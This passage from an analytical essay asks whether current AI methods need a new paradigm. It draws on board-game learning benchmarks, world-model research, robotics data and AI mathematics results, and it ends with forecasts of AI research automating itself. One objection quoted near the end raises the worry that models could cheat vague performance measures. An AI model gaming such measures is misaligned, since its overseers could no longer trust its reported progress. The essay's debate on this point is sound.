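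More practically, Jensen and colleagues require a paradigm to exclude some research projects. If "the present paradigm" includes any system that contains a neural network, almost no future success could count against the claim that it is sufficient. If every useful addition counts as a new paradigm, the claim that AI needs one is almost certain to come true. Forecasters would learn little from either claim, because almost no result could refute it.

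A useful forecast specifies in advance which components a system may use, so that people can check the result without agreeing on what a paradigm is. For example, someone might predict that by the end of 2028 no transformer trained on text, images and reinforcement-learning tasks, with written notes and a code interpreter, will be able to run a given kind of laboratory experiment for less than $1,000. The forecast is wrong if such a system succeeds by then, and right if only a system with a different design does.

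The counting problem also affects the trends. The rising scores of 2019 to 2026 already include the gains from reasoning, tools and retained memory, which developers introduced during that period. Anyone who extends these trends therefore assumes that developers will keep finding additions of similar value about as often, whatever they are called. A forecaster who expects no more such additions should project from the gains that existing methods achieve with more data and computing power, which may be much smaller.

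## Do today's weak domains need a new paradigm?

Critics most often argue that current AI methods cannot produce systems that learn from experience during use or that understand and act in the physical world. Tests from the second half of 2026 have weakened the argument about learning. The argument about the physical world is harder to settle because robots have so little data to learn from that it can be hard to tell whether poor results come from the method or the lack of data.

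### Learning with fixed weights

Developers adjust a language model's parameters, or *weights*, during training and then normally leave them alone. In use, the model computes:

P(next token | context, θ)

θ stands for the weights. The *context* is the text the model is working from, including its instructions, the results of its actions and its own earlier output. Because θ stays the same, two copies of a model with the same context will behave alike apart from chance, even if one has done the job a thousand times. Whatever a model learns on the job has to be in its context, or in stored notes that it reads back into the context later.

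The context also has a maximum length. When a long task fills it, the surrounding software replaces the older text with a summary, a step called *compaction*. The model loses any detail that is missing from both the summary and its notes. People can learn a skill through practice without having to decide which lessons to write down or reread them later.

A model with fixed weights may still be able to learn. A computer's processor doesn't change either, but it can run a program that learns by storing results in memory. Developers could also update the weights during use, but new training can damage old skills, and a separate set of weights for each customer would be expensive. So the practical question is how much a model can learn through its context and notes.

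### Ten attempts at a board game

In July 2026, AI models seemed to gain almost nothing from practising an obscure board game. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, in which a model repeatedly plays the opening segment of *Earthborne Rangers*, a card-based wilderness exploration game. Epoch AI chose an obscure game so that models were unlikely to have learned it in training, and one with little spatial reasoning so that weak vision would not explain poor play. One playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours and offers up to 21 objectives. Each model had the rulebook, a card database, a map and a place for notes. It played 10 or 30 times and was told that only the last fifth of its playthroughs would count.

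The scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed roughly flat, far below the 20 objectives that one experienced player achieved. These models did somewhat better than those of a year earlier, but only because their scores started higher.

Much of the shortfall came from poor basic tactics. In this game, damage is called fatigue and removes cards from the player's deck. The in-game day ends when the deck is empty.

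| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert human | 0.6 | About 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | About 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | About 5.3 |

The models also experimented little. The main choices in building a deck produce 32 types of deck, and the best may be able to score twice as much as the worst. Yet each model used one type in at least half of its practice playthroughs. When Epoch AI gave the models an experienced player's advice, they achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, so bad notes were not their only problem. A more detailed guide, written later, helped more.

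Epoch AI now measures learning by comparing two versions of the test. In one, the model gets eight practice playthroughs before two that count, and in the other it gets only the two that count. Its gain from practice is the difference between its best counted scores in the two versions. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that in July these gains were negative or too small to distinguish from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one experimental setting, and other leading models had gained two or three.

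According to *Benjamin Ou*, Epoch AI's page listing this researcher's reports, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The best human player in Epoch AI's study had used the same card, but no earlier model had worked out how to get the most from it. Epoch AI has since removed the card from the test. It reports that leading models now score, on average, above the median of 13 people who could practise for up to 60 hours.

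These gains are uncertain. The largest comes from one setting, and Epoch AI now usually runs each model only five times. How a model's memory works can matter as much as practice does. With early compaction, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, or nearly three objectives, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. Extending the test to 18 playthroughs made little difference, and Epoch AI dropped that version in September. Even so, a failure shared by several developers' best models disappeared within months, in newer models that still relied on notes and summaries. That is strong evidence against the claim that present methods rule out this kind of learning, but it doesn't show how far the learning can go.

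### Progress within a task and between tasks

Another benchmark from July 2026 seems to contradict the first EBR-bench result. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) found steady improvement in five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which had not improved at the board game. Its 134 tasks cover scientific research, software, optimisation, office work, formal mathematics and games, and human experts spent an average of 57 hours on each. The AI agents worked on each task for at least 12 hours. They could run unlimited tests of their own and submit work to a separate grader that used hidden test cases.

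Averaged over all the tasks, the best score so far followed this curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

Here t is the time spent, S_max is the score the curve approaches, t_mid is the time at which it reaches half of that score, and β controls the curve's steepness. With invented values of 60 for S_max, 3 hours for t_mid and 1 for β, the score is 15 after 1 hour, 30 after 3 hours, 48 after 12 hours and about 56 after 48 hours.

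A curve fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest of the 12 hours to within about a point. Going from 6.5 to 12 hours is less than one doubling of the time, so this hardly tests the estimate of S_max. Progress on individual tasks was also much less regular, with long plateaus and sudden breakthroughs. Among leading models released since September 2025, learning speed roughly doubled every three months.

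The two benchmarks measure different things. In most *EdgeBench* tasks, an agent keeps improving one piece of work, such as a program or a proof, and much of its progress is stored in the work itself. Each new game of *Earthborne Rangers* starts from the beginning, so only general lessons help. *EdgeBench* found that one continuous run beats several independent ones, which suggests the agents' progress wasn't just luck over many attempts. But an agent that starts again loses both its unfinished work and its lessons, so this comparison doesn't show which loss mattered.

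*LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) isolated the lessons by giving agents a series of short games that share a hidden pattern. In one series, the agent has to guess a number between 1 and 1,000, and the answer is always either 137 or 793. Halving the range each time takes up to ten guesses, but an agent that notices the pattern needs at most two.

The researchers can also find out why an agent fails to improve by having one agent play the early games and another take over with the full record. Suppose agent A solves two of the last five games when it continues from its own record, but four when it continues from agent B's. Then A is weak at gathering information. If B solves four of those games using A's record, A had the information it needed but did not use it well.

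Mittal and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, none of which were among the strongest models of 2026. The models sometimes failed because they didn't look for a pattern, and sometimes because they noticed one but didn't act on it reliably. When told the pattern, they sometimes relied on it so heavily that they played the individual games worse.

The researchers then used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at a task, to train models on whole series of games, so that an informative guess in an early game could be rewarded later. The trained models also adapted better to games and patterns they had not been trained on, even though their weights stayed fixed during each series. So at least some of the earlier weakness came from a lack of suitable training. The experiment is weaker evidence about learning a job over several months,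 because a series of short text games is far easier to keep track of.

### The argument for world models

The best-known argument that physical skills need a different method comes from Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who has since founded a company to pursue the alternative. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he argued that an intelligent system needs a *world model*, which predicts what will happen next and how the system's own actions would change it. He considers text a poor source for such a model because people rarely write down what everyone can see.

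LeCun often supports this by calculating how much visual data a young child takes in. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain 2 million bytes a second, the child has received about 10^14 bytes, roughly as much as the text used to train a large language model. LeCun also points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving systems need far more practice.

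The obvious alternative is to train a model to predict video. But most details of a video are unpredictable, such as how each leaf on a tree will move, and a model that tries to predict every pixel spends much of its capacity on them. LeCun's proposal, the *joint embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA), predicts a summary of the scene instead:

1. An encoder turns the current scene into a list of numbers.
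2. Another encoder does the same for the scene a moment later.
3. A predictor receives the first list and the action taken, and tries to produce the second list. Training reduces the difference.
4. To act, the system tries out many possible actions in the predictor and chooses those whose predicted result is closest to its goal.

Training has to prevent the encoders from giving every scene the same numbers, which would make prediction perfect but useless. In 2025 Meta trained a model of this kind, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video and then on only 62 hours of robot recordings. A robot using the model picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in new surroundings 65 to 80% of the time. This is good evidence that video can replace a lot of robot data, though the tasks were short and simple.

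Defenders of language models reply that these models contain more information about the physical world than critics expected. In a 2022 interview, LeCun said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Language models soon answered questions about such situations correctly. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) found that a simple formula could recover the approximate locations of cities and landmarks from a language model's internal activity. For RT-2 (2023), Google DeepMind took a model trained on web text and images and trained it to control a robot. It succeeded in 62% of unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for its predecessor, which lacked the web training.

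But a system can give correct answers even when its internal model is poor. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer trained on taxi routes in Manhattan. It gave nearly perfect directions, but the street map implied by its answers contained impossible streets. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell to 67%. The transformer was small and trained only on routes, so the result may not hold for current models, but it shows why LeCun's supporters want tests in which something changes unexpectedly.

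LeCun's calculation is also weaker than it looks. Successive moments of vision are nearly identical, so a byte of video may contain much less useful information than a byte of text. People who are blind from birth still come to understand the physical world. A teenager learning to drive has had more than 15 years of practice at seeing, moving and predicting what others will do. The comparison with self-driving systems shows that present methods use data inefficiently, but it doesn't show that they would fail with enough data.

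### Too little data or the wrong method?

A robot may fail because of too little training data, a poor training method, or inadequate hands and sensors. Researchers can check the hardware by having a person control the same robot remotely. If the person can fold a shirt with it, the hardware is adequate for folding shirts.

Simulation can help separate the other two causes, because a simulated robot can practise almost without limit. If a method still fails after enormous amounts of simulated practice, the method is probably at fault. If it succeeds in simulation but fails in real homes, it may lack real data, or the simulation may be too inaccurate.

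Researchers can also add real data in stages and see whether performance keeps rising. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence tested its π0.5 model, which builds on a model of text and images, on household chores in homes that were not in its training data. With training data from about 100 environments, it did almost as well as a version trained in the test homes. The main obstacle to doing those chores in a new home was a lack of varied data.

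A direct comparison of two methods would be more convincing, but it requires training both on the same data with similar computing power. Suppose, using invented figures, that a robot fails at 40% of its tasks after 10,000 hours of data, and a useful product can fail at no more than 5%. The failure rate must then halve three times. If the present method needs ten times as much data for each halving, it will need 10 million hours. If a rival method needs only three times as much, it will need 270,000. "Too little data" and "the wrong method" can therefore describe the same situation. A company with 10,000 robots could collect 10 million hours in a year or so, while a company with 100 robots would need a better method.

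Similar tests would work for learning on the job. A company could give a model the notes it had written over six months of work and compare it with a fresh copy on the same new assignments. If the advantage kept growing as the notes accumulated, present methods would have passed a much harder test than a board game. If it levelled off after a few weeks while a system with changing weights continued to improve, that would support a new paradigm. For now, models still fall short on broad tests of real work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 none of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met Epoch's standard for an employee on real tasks from Epoch's own work.

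### Researchers who expect a new paradigm

Many researchers have doubted present methods. In a survey for the 2025 presidential panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of 475 respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. The panel published its report in March 2025, before most of the results described here. The survey's wording also leaves unclear whether reinforcement learning and longer reasoning count as current approaches.

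François Chollet's objection is about efficiency. In 2025 he co-founded Ndea to combine deep learning with *program synthesis*, in which a system searches for a short program that explains a few examples. Such a program can be exactly right after two or three examples, where a neural network may need thousands. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 have weakened this objection. ARC Prize found that Astra used 52% fewer actions per level than the median person. But Chollet's definition of intelligence also accounts for earlier experience, and outsiders do not know what Astra's training contained. ARC Prize adds that the benchmark's games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world.

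Jerry Tworek, who led work on reasoning models at OpenAI and left in January 2026, has argued that models still lack a good way to update what they know after a failure. His opinion carries some weight because he helped build the methods he is criticising. The later gains on EBR-bench suggest that notes can partly make up for this lack, at least over ten games.

### Mathematics in 2026

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from mathematics, where AI systems went in three years from failing at arithmetic to proving famous conjectures.

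| Year | What leading AI systems could do |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Could not reliably add four-digit numbers |
| 2024 | Solved few problems from high-school competitions |
| 2025 | Reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad |
| Early 2026 | Solved some open problems posed by Paul Erdős, which may have had little earlier attention |
| September 2026 | Solved the Navier–Stokes problem |
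| November 2026 | Proved the Riemann hypothesis, with a mathematician |

Most of this history comes from Patel's *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath by the time of its release.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal AI system had proved that such a flow can break down. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) reports that the work took 88 hours and 10,000 AI agents.

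Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, with Claude and released the proof on 20 November (Pagel, 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of a mathematical argument. Lean users certified it within a day. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several separate programs checked the logic. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #196*).

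Nobody had to understand 17 million lines to know that the proof was correct. Being able to check a result without understanding it is a great advantage for an AI system, because the system can try enormous numbers of ideas and easily discard the failures.

### What mathematics shows about other domains

The results refute the claim that language models can only repeat or slightly rearrange what people have already written. They also weaken a common kind of argument for a ceiling on capability, which is based on what models do badly today. Mathematics did not need a new paradigm, if the present one is defined broadly to include reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and tools. Yet in 2023 a critic could have pointed to models' failures at simple addition as a sign that one was needed.

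They are much weaker evidence about learning on the job or household robotics, because mathematics has several advantages that these domains lack. Almost all mathematical knowledge is written down, the problems don't change while someone works on them, and thousands of agents can work at once. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, the Navier–Stokes proof took 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work. Playing *Earthborne Rangers* ten times takes a person 20 to 40 hours. Learning from experience is meant to bring improvement after a few attempts, so success after a vast number of attempts is little evidence of that ability. Robots can also make that many attempts cheaply only in simulation.

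The mathematical results may only slightly change a forecaster's estimate for robotics. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that present methods are enough for household robotics, and would have given the mathematical results a 90% chance if they are enough and a 70% chance if they are not, since even many sceptics expected fast progress where answers are easy to check. The results then raise the estimate to only about 56%. Someone who had thought the results almost impossible without a very general method should change their mind much more.

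The evidence is limited within mathematics too. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI systems can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. These abilities are harder to score than proofs. If AI systems began to propose definitions and questions that mathematicians found fruitful, that would be better evidence of progress beyond checkable work than another famous proof. Some mathematicians expect this, and *A beginning for mathematics* (Litt, 2026) takes as a premise that AI systems will soon be robustly superhuman at most or all aspects of the subject.

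### Could AI find the missing methods?

Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, changed position in November 2026, largely because of mathematics. Earlier in the year, Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best human experts in every field by 2030.

This forecast assumes only that present methods are good enough to automate AI research, which would then find whatever is missing. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still holds that current models lack basic learning abilities, and remarks that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't work as a video editor. Patel could therefore be right about 2030 even if LeCun is right that physical skills need a new paradigm.

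The argument depends on AI research being like the part of mathematics that AI does well. Patel gives two reasons to think it is. AI companies mainly want to know whether a training recipe works, and don't need a deep theory of why. They also have measures that a program can compute, such as a model's error in predicting text it has not seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel also commissioned a study of pretraining from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data explained more of the progress than better model designs. Most of the data improvement came from filtering data and generating it artificially, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other subjects.

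Cindy Wu, responding to Patel, objects that the hard part is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't cheat. The study of pretraining does not address this objection, since prediction error was already an agreed measure. Experiments are also much more expensive in AI research than in mathematics. Software can check a proof on an ordinary computer, but a training method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and finding out requires a large training run.

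Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, takes a position between these views. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives a 10 to 20% chance that within three years AI systems will speed up AI research enormously without a matching increase in computing power or data, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance of such a speed-up above 50%, and expects limitations such as the need for huge amounts of data to disappear quickly once it begins. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, is closer to Kokotajlo. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Christiano's estimate of a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down.

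Despite the longer timeline, Erdil expects quick progress in both weak domains. Erdil predicts that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that do simple physical tasks such as folding laundry at about human speed. Erdil and Kokotajlo therefore disagree mostly about how fast AI can improve itself, and much less about whether it can learn games or fold laundry.

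Both predictions can be checked, but whether a success counted for or against a new paradigm would depend on how the system was built and trained. A system that beat an obscure game after a few hours of play would have learned from experience, but it might not have if its developer had already trained it on thousands of similar games. A laundry robot that worked in unfamiliar homes would be evidence for present methods if it used a language model trained further on robot data, and for LeCun's approach if it planned with a learned world model, though many robots may combine the two.
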